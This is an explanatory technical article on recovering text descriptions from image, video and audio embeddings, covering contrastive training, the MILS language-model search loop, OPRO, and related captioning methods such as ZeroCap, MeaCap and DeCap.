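# Turning image, video and audio embeddings into text by language-model search, and what the results show about embeddings

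## Shared embedding spaces and the problem of turning a vector into text

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder computes from an input such as a photograph, a sound recording or a sentence. Engineers use embeddings mainly for search and classification, because a good encoder gives similar vectors to inputs with similar content. A search engine can embed a query and return the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, so a person can't tell what an input is about by looking at any one of them.

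A multimodal embedding model has encoders for several kinds of input and maps them all into one shared vector space. A photo of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" end up near each other, so we can use the model to score how well any sentence fits any picture. It is harder to find a sentence that describes a picture, video or sound when given only its vector. *LLMs can see and hear without any training* (Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model that never receives the input itself, only scores for its guesses. How far we can trust such a sentence as an account of what the vector contains depends a good deal on how the vectors are produced.

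### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product (the sum of the pairwise products of the entries), and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

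Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose an image encoder turns a photo of a dog running on a beach into (4, 3), a vector of length 5, and the text encoder produces these vectors for three candidate captions:

| Candidate caption | Vector | Length | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog runs on a beach | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
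| a dog sleeps on a sofa | (2, 0) | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| a bowl of soup | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |

A vector's length doesn't affect the score, so a caption at (30, 40) would also score 0.96. In this made-up space, the sofa caption scores 0.80 even though it is false of the photo, because the part about the dog is correct.

### How two encoders come to share a space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the image-text model that much of the later work builds on. They collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At first they trained a network to predict each image's text word by word. This was slow because very different texts can accompany the same picture, so they switched to the easier problem of predicting which text, as a whole, belongs to which image. This affects later attempts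 to turn an image's vector back into text, because training never requires the vector to preserve the wording of a caption and gives little reason to preserve visual details that don't help tell one pair from another.

A training step starts from a batch of $N$ pairs (CLIP used 32,768). The image encoder $f$ and the text encoder $g$ embed everything, and each vector is then divided by its own length, which gives $x_i$ for image $i$ and $y_i$ for its text. With all lengths equal to 1, the cosine similarity is just the dot product. Of the $N^2$ possible pairings, $N$ are real. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, rewards high similarity for those and low similarity for the rest:

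$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The left fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true text for image $i$ among all texts in the batch. The right fraction is the same for the true image of text $i$. This is called a contrastive loss because it compares each true pair with the other possible pairings in the batch. The model learns the scale $t$ along with its other parameters. If the three captions above were the whole batch and $t$ were 10, their probabilities would be about 0.83, 0.17 and 0.00006, and the image's term in the loss would be −log 0.83, or 0.18. Further training would lower this term mostly by making the sofa caption less similar to the image. Radford and colleagues capped $t$ at 100. At that value, a difference of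 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two captions by about 2.7, so differences that look like noise can substantially change the probabilities.

SigLIP, a model that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced, replaces the competition within a batch by a separate yes-or-no question for each pairing:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

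Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training starts at $t=10$ and $b=-10$. With those values the three captions get match probabilities of about 0.40, 0.12 and 0.00005, which need not add up to 1. The offset starts low because nearly all pairings in a large batch are wrong, and a model that started at even odds would spend its early steps correcting for that. The loss scores each pairing independently, so it needs less memory than CLIP's, and Zhai and colleagues found that it did clearly better than CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000. Both formulas rank captions of a single image in order of cosine similarity, because $t$ and $b$ are the same for every candidate.

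Both losses treat every other text in the batch as a mismatch. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains two photos of a dog on a beach, for example, the second photo's caption may also fit the first photo, but training would push that caption away from it. Training also doesn't bring matching images and texts all the way together. *BiCLIP*, a 2026 paper on adapting such models, notes that SigLIP, like CLIP, has a modality gap, meaning that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space.

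Extending CLIP to video takes only a modest change. In *InternVid*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) started from CLIP's two encoders, let the visual encoder relate patches across frames as well as within a frame, and continued contrastive training on clips paired with machine-written captions. In retrieval tests, the resulting model, ViCLIP, takes eight evenly spaced frames per video, so the embedding contains no information about an event that occurs between two of them. Researchers still use the design. *LAION-BVD* (2026) reports better results from ViCLIP after training on a newer video collection.

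*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) aligned sound with text indirectly. It froze an existing pair of image and text encoders and trained an audio encoder to place each soundtrack near the frames of its own video. Because the frames already lay near matching texts, the sounds did too, even though training used no audio-text pairs. This alignment is weak but measurable. Given a caption from Clotho, a collection of described recordings, ImageBind ranked the right recording first among 1,045 in 6.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance and 12.6% for a model trained on audio with text. *EBind* (Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) binds images, text, video, audio and 3D shapes in one model of 1.8 billion parameters that can outperform models 4 to 17 times its size.

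### Inversion as a search

Inversion means recovering an input, or a description of it, from its embedding. Write $e$ for the target embedding, $g$ for the text encoder and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of all texts. Inversion into text is then the search for

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\cos\big(g(x),e\big)$$

that is, for the text whose embedding is most similar to the target. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, state the problem in this form for the case where $e$ is itself the embedding of some unknown text. For a picture $I$, the target is $e=f(I)$ and the rest stays the same. In the toy example the answer is "a dog runs on a beach", and finding it is trivial because $\mathcal{T}$ has three members.

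Finding the text that best matches a vector is hard because text is discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker, and calculus gives the direction that raises the score, but no text lies a tenth of the way from "dog" to "horse", so text can't be adjusted in such small steps. Trying every possible text is also infeasible. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 8 × 10<sup>46</sup> strings of ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to score one by one.

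Near-ties between candidates are a harder problem, because a faster computer does not remove them. On passages averaging 81 tokens, the best reconstructions by Morris and colleagues had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target, but only 8% were exactly right. A picture has no original sentence to recover. "A dog runs on a beach", "a brown dog runs on sand" and "a beach with a running dog" may all score almost the same, and the vector may or may not contain any information about the dog's colour. When scores are this close, the result depends heavily on which candidates the search tried. If a language model proposes them, the result depends heavily on the language prior, which is the text the model gives high probability before it has any information about the target.

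Researchers reconstructed images from their vector representations before they tried the same with text. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used gradient descent to find an image whose internal representation matched a given one, with an explicit penalty on images that look unnatural. From a single 1,000-number code, it produced five different images that were practically equivalent to the network. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) trained a second network to do the inversion and recovered colours and rough contours, even from class probabilities. For text, *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) recovered 50% to 70% of the words behind sentence embeddings, and Morris and colleagues later recovered whole short texts exactly. In *Do text embeddings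 perfectly encode text?* (The Gradient, 2024), Jack Morris left open how the idea would carry over to other kinds of data. A year later, Ashutosh and colleagues reported producing text from the embeddings of images, videos and sounds.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

In ordinary image captioning, the person or model has the pixels and can go back to them to check details, such as the words on a small street sign in the corner. Many different sentences count as good captions.

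Recovering a description from the embedding alone is different because the pixels are gone. Morris's essay in The Gradient cites the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about its source. If the encoder discarded the lettering on the sign, a reconstruction that names the street is a guess, even if the name is right. A recovered description is faithful only if its claims are true of the image and the embedding supports them. Checking a sentence against the photo shows whether it is true, but not whether the embedding supports it.

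Recovering the exact text behind a text embedding has a single right answer, and a search can check each guess by embedding it with the encoder that produced the target. The original text gives a cosine similarity of exactly 1, and Morris and colleagues treat two texts with the same embedding as rare enough to ignore. Captions for an image embedding can't be checked this way, because even the best one scores well below 1 and nobody knows the best attainable score beforehand.

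Captioning and embedding inversion are easy to confuse here because Ashutosh and colleagues report their results as captioning but also describe their method as a way to invert embeddings into text. The benchmark measures captioning, since the test images are available and have captions written by people. But the language model receives information about each image only through similarity scores, so the method itself performs inversion.

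### Access to the encoder, and search without gradients

What a searcher can do also depends on access to the encoder. Song and Raghunathan define white-box access as knowing a model's architecture and all its parameters, and black-box access as being able only to compute the embeddings of chosen inputs. The parameters allow a searcher to compute derivatives. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) used derivatives to generate images from text. They started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the image's cosine similarity with a prompt. The images were often recognisable, but they also contained details that the prompt had not specified. For "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98% of the images as showing a man.

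A searcher with black-box access cannot compute derivatives, but each query may still return a lot of information. Morris and colleagues embed a guess, receive its full vector, and feed the difference between that vector and the target to a trained correction model, vec2text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies the same method to current commercial embedding models. A searcher who receives only the cosine similarity has much less information, because each query returns one number instead of hundreds.

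Gradient-free search uses only that one number. It scores candidates and uses the scores to choose what to try next, without computing a derivative of the scoring model. The method can be used even when gradients are available, as they are for SigLIP, whose weights are public. Because the search needs only scores, one can replace the image scorer with a video or audio scorer and leave the search unchanged. The drawback is that each score provides little feedback. If "a dog sleeps on a sofa" scores 0.80, the score doesn't show that the dog is right and the sofa is wrong. The search has to find that out by scoring other sentences, some with the dog and some with the sofa, so it depends heavily on choosing sensible sentences to try next.

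## How the language model searches: the generator and scorer loop

Random edits to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, and a search that gets back only one number per sentence can't spend many tries on it. A language model writes fluent sentences and can continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. Ashutosh and colleagues use both abilities in MILS (Multimodal Iterative LLM Solver). MILS has a generator, the language model that proposes candidate texts, and a scorer, the embedding model that rates each candidate against the target. Neither is trained for the task. MILS adapts to a particular picture by changing the generator's prompt from round to round as the scores come in.

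### The algorithm

For images, the generator is Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the scorer is SigLIP. As before, $e$ is the target embedding and $g$ is the text encoder.

```
Given: target embedding e, text encoder g, generator G,
       starting captions C, list size K = 50, steps T = 10

 1. for each caption x in C:
 2.     score(x) = cos(g(x), e)
 3. P = the K captions in C with the highest scores
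 4. repeat T times, or until P hardly changes:
 5.     L = the captions in P with their scores, in order of score
 6.     N = M new captions that G writes from the instructions and L
 7.     for each caption x in N:
 8.         score(x) = cos(g(x), e)
 9.     P = the K captions in P and N together with the highest scores
10. return the caption in P with the highest score
```

Lines 1 to 3 compare the target with about 30,000 ready-made phrases and keep the closest 50, without using the language model. The generator then gets those 50 with their scores and writes new captions, the scorer rates them, and the best 50 go into the next prompt. Ashutosh and colleagues don't give a value for M, which appears in their prompt as a placeholder, or say whether an old caption can stay on the list when the new ones are worse. Line 9 assumes it can.

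If M were 50, ten iterations would add only 500 captions to the 30,000 already scored. Scoring the starting set again for each image takes little compute, because the captions are always the same and their embeddings can be computed once and stored. Ashutosh and colleagues took these 30,000 captions from an existing set, although *Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?* (Benhammou, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) describes them as generated anew for each image. Benhammou and colleagues also reran the published code unchanged on 5,000 images. Their logs contain 11 captions per image, one from the starting set and ten from the iterations, which matches the loop described above.

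### The starting captions

Llama's search starts from phrases that another language model wrote for research on the inner workings of CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) looked for short texts that describe what single attention heads, components of CLIP's image encoder, contribute to an embedding. GPT-3.5 wrote the large pool of phrases this required. Its prompt was to list, for every class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, 40 characteristics that are true of almost all images of that class, without mentioning the class name. The answers contained 28,767 different sentences. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) used the same prompt to describe single neurons, and Ashutosh and colleagues cite its set of phrases for MILS.

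Few of these phrases could serve as captions. Examples include "Image with a wiry, weather-resistant coat", "Photo taken in a train yard" and "Rescue equipment". Some name an animal despite the instruction, such as "Image with a Border Terrier jumping". The best 50 for a photo are therefore more like a list of clues, which the generator has to combine into a description of one scene.

Some evidence suggests that phrases of this kind cover much of what a CLIP embedding contains. When the 2023 paper approximated each head's contribution using only the directions of 60 phrases, the model classified ImageNet photos with 72.77% accuracy, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Classification is an easy test, though, because it needs only enough information to tell one class from another, which is much less than a caption for a crowded kitchen needs.

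### What the generator receives

Suppose the target is a photo of a brown dog running on wet sand with a ball in its mouth, and suppose the list has room for three captions instead of 50. The part of the prompt that concerns this photo might then read:

```
0.16  Image with a Border Terrier jumping
0.17  Photo taken at the seaside
0.19  Silhouette of a running dog
```

All the scores in this example are invented. The terrier and silhouette phrases are real samples from the GPT-3.5 pool, and the seaside phrase is invented in the same style.

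The actual list has the same layout, with one score and one caption per row. The prompt contains no other information about the photo, so two photos that produced the same list would give the generator the same prompt.

The rest of the prompt stays the same for every image. It tells the generator that a higher score means a better description, and to write new descriptions of up to ten words that maximise the score and contain elements unique to this image. The generator may introduce new elements, combine elements from different captions, or rephrase, shorten or simplify a caption. The prompt also advises, "Be creative and don't be afraid to come up with erroneous descriptions". This is sensible for a search because a wrong guess uses only one query and should get a low score. But it also makes the score the only safeguard against invented details in the final caption.

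### Three rounds of an invented search

In this small version, the generator writes three captions per round, and the best three, old or new, go into the next prompt.

| Round | New caption | Invented score | How the generator could arrive at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog running along the seaside | 0.25 | combines two phrases and drops "silhouette" |
| 1 | Border Terrier leaping at the seaside | 0.22 | combines two phrases and rephrases "jumping" |
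| 1 | Silhouette of a dog at sunset | 0.14 | adds a sunset |
| 2 | Terrier running on a beach with a ball | 0.29 | combines the two best captions and adds a ball |
| 2 | Brown dog sprinting across wet sand | 0.28 | rephrases the best caption and adds a colour and wet sand |
| 2 | Dog running along the seaside with its owner | 0.23 | adds an owner |
| 3 | Brown dog running on wet sand with a ball | 0.32 | combines the two best captions and drops "terrier" |
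| 3 | Brown dog running on wet sand with a stick | 0.30 | replaces the ball with a stick |
| 3 | Dog with a ball | 0.27 | drops everything else |

After round 1, the list contains the captions that scored 0.25 and 0.22 and the old silhouette phrase, which scored 0.19. After round 2, it contains the captions that scored 0.29, 0.28 and 0.25. The search stops after round 3 and returns the caption that scored 0.32.

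The ball came from the language prior. Sentences about dogs on beaches often mention balls, so a language model is likely to propose one. If the dog were carrying a shoe, the generator might never propose one, and the final caption would omit the object or name the wrong one.

Each score applies to a whole caption, so a wrong detail can also stay in if a right one raises the score by more. If the dog were black, "brown" in "Brown dog sprinting across wet sand" might lower the score by 0.01 while "wet sand" raised it by 0.04. The generator has no instruction to test the colour separately.

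### Video and sound

MILS needs few changes for other kinds of input. Llama 3.1 8B remains the generator throughout.

| | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | SigLIP | ViCLIP | ImageBind |
| What the scorer embeds | one image | 8 frames of the video | the recording |
| Starting captions | about 30,000, from ImageNet class names | the same set | about 50,000, from AudioSet labels |
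| Length requested | up to 10 words | up to 20–25 words | under 20 words |

Phrases describing images would be a poor starting point for sounds, so Ashutosh and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write a new set. They gave it labels from AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound clips, and asked for 50 captions per label, in complete sentences of 15 to 20 words. The prompt excludes anything inaudible, such as sunshine or colours. These sentences already look like finished captions, as in the prompt's example "Heavy rain falls on pavement and roofs".

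Video has no set of starting phrases of its own, so its search begins with phrases about still pictures. Few of these describe an action that unfolds over time, so the generator has to add such actions.

### Why a stored embedding is enough

Ashutosh and colleagues run MILS on the original files, but the loop needs each file only once, to compute $e$. All three scorers in the table have one encoder for text and another for the image, video or sound. Once $e$ is computed, each score depends only on $e$ and the embedding of the candidate caption. Someone with a database of image embeddings and the matching text encoder could therefore run the pseudocode unchanged, without the images.

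Some scorers would need the picture again for every candidate, such as a model that processes picture and caption together. Style transfer, one of MILS's own applications, also needs it each time. There, the generator writes editing instructions, and the scorer compares the colours and textures of the edited picture with those of a style image.

Ashutosh and colleagues also use inversion for what they call cross-modal arithmetic. They turn an image and a sound into text separately, have a language model merge the two captions into one sentence, and give that sentence to an image generator. In one example from their prompt, captions about a crane on grass and waves crashing on a shore become a sentence about a crane beside the shore. Despite the name, the method doesn't add vectors. Because the result is text, any text-to-image model can use it, whereas ImageBind's own demonstrations needed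 an image generator that worked in a compatible embedding space.

### Evolutionary search with a language model

MILS is a form of evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes altered copies of the candidates in a population, scores them, and keeps the best. In MILS the population is the list of 50 captions, and the score is the similarity score. A traditional genetic algorithm also needs hand-written rules for mutation, which changes one candidate, and crossover, which mixes two. MILS instead asks the language model in English for new captions, and the model's training keeps nearly all of them grammatical and plausible.

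The idea is older than MILS. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work from 2022 and 2023 in which language models mutated the code of simulated robots, proposed crossovers for images and programs, and evolved designs for neural networks. The paper's own method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), is the closest predecessor of MILS. Its prompt contains a task description and the best solutions so far with their scores. The model writes new solutions, and the program scores them and adds them to the list.

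In one test, the model had to find the slope and intercept of a hidden straight line. It saw only the pairs of numbers tried so far and how well each pair fitted. When the answer lay within the range of the starting guesses, GPT-4 found it in about 4 to 6 steps on average, after trying 17 to 26 different pairs. For the two answers farthest outside that range, it needed 38 and 50 steps. So a language model can work out where to search next from past guesses and their scores alone, but it needs many more steps when it starts far from the answer.

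Yang and colleagues mainly used OPRO to find instructions that make another language model better at a task. On grade-school maths problems, the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5% on the sample that guided the search. By step 6 OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%, and at step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. To check whether the feedback mattered, they also had the model write 50 instructions at once without seeing any scores. None beat the starting instruction. OPRO had found its 78.2% instruction in fewer than 50 tries, so the gain came from feeding the scores back and not simply from trying many candidates.

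Yang and colleagues also varied the prompt, and several of their findings bear on MILS:

- Showing the scores worked better than showing the same instructions in the same order without scores.
- Listing the best solutions last worked better than listing them first or in random order. A possible reason is that the end of a prompt influences a model's output most.
- With a fixed number of tries, eight new solutions per step did best overall. Fewer made the search less stable, and more left too few rounds of feedback.
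- A sampling temperature of 1.0 did best. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 and 0.5 the model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the history.

OPRO's prompt includes a few sample maths problems, and removing them made the results much worse. MILS gives its generator no sample of the target, so the generator's only information about the picture comes from the scored captions. This probably explains why MILS needs tens of thousands of starting phrases for captioning but none for improving an image generator's prompts, where the user's original request is in the prompt from the beginning.

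### What the ablations found

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. For captioning, Ashutosh and colleagues ran theirs on 1,000 random images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photos with human-written captions. At each step, they tracked the similarity score and SPICE, which measures how well a caption's meaning agrees with the human captions. Both rose, then levelled off after 10 to 20 steps. The search uses only the similarity score to choose captions, so the rise in SPICE shows that it was, on average, finding better descriptions. The average can still hide individual captions that got worse as their similarity scores rose.

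The same pattern appeared when MILS rewrote prompts for an image generator. Human judges compared the resulting pictures with those from the original prompts, and their preference for the MILS versions grew over the steps.

Performance fell when Ashutosh and colleagues used only part of the starting set, and they report a strong positive correlation between the number of starting captions and the final result. They conclude that the set is critical for giving the generator enough variety. This dependence on the starting set limits how much of the result can be attributed to the language model. A large share of the information about a picture enters the search at line 3, when the scorer picks 50 phrases out of 30,000, before the generator has written anything.

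Larger generators and scorers generally did better, with the most promising gains from larger generators. Among the open language models tested, Llama did best and Mistral came a close second. SigLIP was the best scorer among models of equal size, though the others also did well. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), subtitled "The Limitations of Small-Scale LLMs as Optimizers", also suggests that a stronger generator would help. It tested OPRO on maths problems with LLaMA-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and with Google's Gemini-Pro. The 8-billion-parameter generator in MILS is small by that paper's standard, and current language models are far more capable.

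MILS chooses captions for the next prompt greedily, always taking the top 50. Ashutosh and colleagues also considered an ε-greedy rule, which includes a few low-scoring captions for variety. The greedy rule did best in their initial experiments, but they give no figures for the comparison.

### Where the search gets stuck

Greedy selection can get stuck at a local optimum, a caption that scores higher than every small variation of itself but lower than some quite different caption. After several rounds, the 50 surviving captions may be nearly identical, so combining them produces little new. In the invented example, the search would get stuck if all the surviving captions contained "terrier" and every attempt to replace that word also removed something useful.

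The ten-word limit adds to the problem. "Brown dog running on wet sand with a ball" already has nine words, so the generator has to drop another detail to mention a lighthouse in the background. The search keeps the new caption only if the lighthouse adds more to the score than the dropped detail did. A caption that omits the lighthouse is therefore weak evidence that the embedding contains no information about it.

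OPRO shows how far a stalled search can end up from the best answer. Yang and colleagues gave three language models the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. All three found the best route every time with 10 points, but none did with 50. GPT-4, the stronger model, also got stuck, but its routes were on average 11% longer than the best ones, compared with 133% for GPT-3.5.

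Combining two good candidates can also produce a bad one. On the maths problems, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. This probably happens less often with captions. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a merged caption will usually score near its sources or above them. This may partly explain why MILS levels off within 20 steps, while Yang and colleagues ran OPRO for 200 by default.

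Ashutosh and colleagues note that MILS's performance also depends on whether the generator can produce diverse candidates and whether the scorer gives accurate feedback. If the generator never proposes the right detail, or the scorer rates a wrong one just as highly, the loop will settle on something else, however many steps it runs.

### Variants from 2026

Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) argue in *PromptEvolver* that methods which refine a single line of candidates easily get trapped in local optima. To try to avoid this, they use an explicit evolutionary algorithm with a population of ten prompts. To produce a new prompt, the program picks two parents, each the better of two prompts drawn at random. If the two draws are always different prompts, each parent has a 20% chance of being the best of the ten and an 11% chance of being the fifth-best, so middling prompts continue to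 contribute. A language model merges the parents and sometimes makes one to three further edits, and the program keeps the best ten of the old and new prompts.

PromptEvolver searches for a prompt that will make an image generator reproduce a given picture, so it scores each prompt by comparing the generated pictures with the original. As a control, the same model wrote all 60 prompts at once and the best was kept, while PromptEvolver wrote its 60 in batches of ten. The paper reports that the evolved prompts consistently did better than this control and the other methods tested, by up to 7.8%. Like the one-step test of OPRO, this suggests that feedback between rounds helps more than extra first attempts.

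PromptEvolver's language model sees the target picture at every merge and edit and can check each claim against it, so PromptEvolver does not invert embeddings. Its method of picking parents doesn't require the picture and could be used in MILS, though it isn't obvious that MILS would benefit. PromptEvolver starts from ten prompts and has to preserve their variety, whereas MILS starts from 30,000 phrases and runs for only ten steps, which may be why the greedy rule did well in MILS.

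*LatentLens* (2026) applies a similar search to vectors inside a language model that processes images. It starts from the phrases in a fixed collection that best match a visual embedding and evolves them into new ones. The evolved phrases have a higher cosine similarity to the embedding than the originals, mostly because they place the same content in a more fitting context.

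## Other ways of getting text from an image embedding

MILS scores only whole captions. Other methods score unfinished sentences, and some don't search at all. They differ mainly in how they choose the next piece of text, which affects how readable the text is and how much of it comes from the language prior.

### Steering a language model token by token

Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroCap*, combined CLIP with the language model GPT-2 without training either of them for captioning. GPT-2 starts from the words "Image of a" and continues one token at a time. Each token takes four steps:

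1. GPT-2 computes its 512 most probable next tokens.
2. CLIP scores the sentence so far with each of these tokens added, and a softmax turns the 512 scores into probabilities.
3. Five steps of gradient descent change GPT-2's context cache (the stored vectors for the earlier tokens) so that GPT-2's own probabilities move towards those from CLIP.
4. GPT-2 adds a token according to the adjusted probabilities.

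A second loss term keeps the adjusted probabilities close to GPT-2's original ones, which preserves the grammar. ZeroCap computes derivatives through GPT-2 but not through CLIP, so it needs access to GPT-2's internals but only similarity scores from CLIP.

ZeroCap chooses one token at a time, so it can miss words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. For example, GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and ZeroCap described zebras as striped animals because it didn't pick "zeb". Tewel and colleagues reduced the problem with beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at each step instead of only the best one.

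On MSCOCO, ZeroCap scored 14.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording agrees with human captions. VinVL, a model trained on captioned images, scored 140.9. ZeroCap did better on CLIPScore, a rescaled form of CLIP's cosine similarity, scoring 0.87 to VinVL's 0.78. Tewel and colleagues attribute the low CIDEr score partly to style, since ZeroCap never learned how MSCOCO's annotators write. But CLIPScore favours ZeroCap, because the method optimises almost the same quantity.

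Later work has used the method without CLIP. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) trained a small network to map the features of ordinary image classifiers into a text encoder's space, with class names as the only text, and then used an adapted ZeroCap to turn the mapped features into captions. Their best classifier reached a CIDEr of 17.9 without further changes to the captioning method. The target vector therefore doesn't have to come from a model trained on image-caption pairs.

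### Adding and subtracting embeddings

ZeroCap needs only a target vector, which doesn't have to come from a picture. When Tewel and colleagues subtracted the embedding of an airplane photo from that of an airplane caricature, ZeroCap generated "A caricature illustration" from the difference. Subtracting the embedding of one basketball from that of many gave "a bunch", and adding the embeddings of an apple and a phone gave "Apple's iPhone released". This arithmetic is done on the vectors themselves, unlike MILS's cross-modal arithmetic.

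Some differences produced text that made no sense. A skateboard tournament minus a skateboard gave "The event", but the reverse subtraction gave "schematic fossil view". There may be no short phrase for what a skateboard has that a tournament lacks.

Adding and subtracting embeddings can express an analogy. An image of Obama minus the American flag plus the German flag gave "Angela Merkel". Tewel and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 such relations of five kinds, such as food to country and CEO to company. The right word appeared among the first five generated words in 28% to 33% of cases, depending on the kind. ClipCap, a captioning model that also combines CLIP with GPT-2 but is trained on MSCOCO, reached at most 5% on four of the five kinds. Some of ZeroCap's errors were near misses, such as Sydney for Canberra, and others were generic text such as "flickr image". The comparison did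 not include a run with an unrelated target vector, which would show how often the language prior alone produces the right word.

### Concepts from a memory of captions

For a photo of a slice of pie, ZeroCap wrote "A large dessert eaten in the 2016 New Hampshire State Hotel". The hotel is a confabulation, a specific but false claim about the picture. *MeaCap* (Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that CLIP's score does little to prevent such claims. ZeroCap's caption had a CLIPScore of 0.87, higher than the 0.84 for MeaCap's own caption, "A slice of lemon pie with a spoon on a serving plate".

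MeaCap tries to prevent confabulation by choosing the main content before it writes a sentence. It uses a memory of captions, which in the main test come from CC3M, a set of three million web images with descriptions. CLIP finds the five captions most similar to the image, and a parser extracts the things they mention. MeaCap then merges near-synonyms such as "bear" and "teddy bear" and keeps a concept only if it appears in more than half of the five captions. For the pie, this left "slice lemon pie" and "serving plate".

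MeaCap then uses CBART, a language model that expands keywords into a sentence by inserting and replacing words. For each word, MeaCap takes 200 candidates from CBART and picks the one with the highest weighted sum of its probability, the resulting sentence's similarity to the image, and that sentence's average similarity to the five retrieved captions.

MeaCap scored 42.5 on CIDEr, compared with 25.6 for simply returning the closest caption in the memory. An ablation shows where the gain came from:

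| Parts in use | CIDEr on MSCOCO |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the image, no retrieved concepts | 12.7 |
| Retrieved concepts, no similarity scores for words | 31.1 |
| Retrieved concepts and similarity to the image | 38.6 |
| All parts, including similarity to the retrieved captions | 42.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the retrieved concepts, much as MILS depends on its 30,000 starting phrases. But the majority rule can leave out things that are in the picture. If only one of the five captions mentions a boat in the background, the boat isn't among the concepts.

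### Decoders that learn from text alone

A trained decoder can replace the search. In *DeCap*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model from scratch to reproduce captions from their CLIP text embeddings, so training required no images. The decoder hardly works when given image embeddings directly, with a CIDEr of only 8.1, because the modality gap puts them outside the region covered in training.

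DeCap therefore replaces the image embedding $e$ with a weighted average of caption embeddings $m_i$ from a memory of a million captions:

$$e_{\text{proj}}=\sum_i w_i\,m_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{100\,m_i\cdot e}}{\sum_k e^{100\,m_k\cdot e}}$$

The exponents use base e, and all vectors have length 1. A caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 lower than another's gets less than a hundredth of the other's weight. This step raised CIDEr to 42.1. But the decoder no longer receives the image embedding itself, so anything in the embedding that no caption in the memory expresses is lost.

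The training text also matters a lot. With the same image encoder, DeCap scored 50.6 when it was trained on descriptions from a stock-photo site and 31.9 when it was trained on novels.

CapDec, introduced in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP* (Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson, 2022), instead changes the training by adding random noise to each caption's embedding before the decoder reconstructs the caption. The decoder thus learns to produce the same caption for a range of nearby embeddings, which will often include the matching image's embedding. Nukrai et al. set the amount of noise by measuring the distances between embeddings of different captions of the same image, using only 15 images.

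Noise often helps neural networks, so Nukrai and colleagues tested their explanation that it helped here by addressing the modality gap. Noise didn't improve the reconstruction of captions from text embeddings, or ClipCap, which trains on image embeddings and so has no modality gap. Both results support their explanation. Shifting every image embedding by the average difference between image and text embeddings helped less than the best noise level, which suggests that the gap isn't a constant offset.

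CapDec scored 91.8 on MSCOCO when trained on MSCOCO's captions, but only 27.3 on the same test when trained on captions from Flickr30k, another set of described photos. Much of the higher score therefore depends on having learned what MSCOCO captions are like, so it doesn't measure how much information the embedding contains. The decoders also do poorly on subjects that their training text rarely mentions. For a picture of Spider-Man, DeCap produced "A person that is on the ground and is holding his device", while ZeroCap came closer with "Image of a Web Hero".

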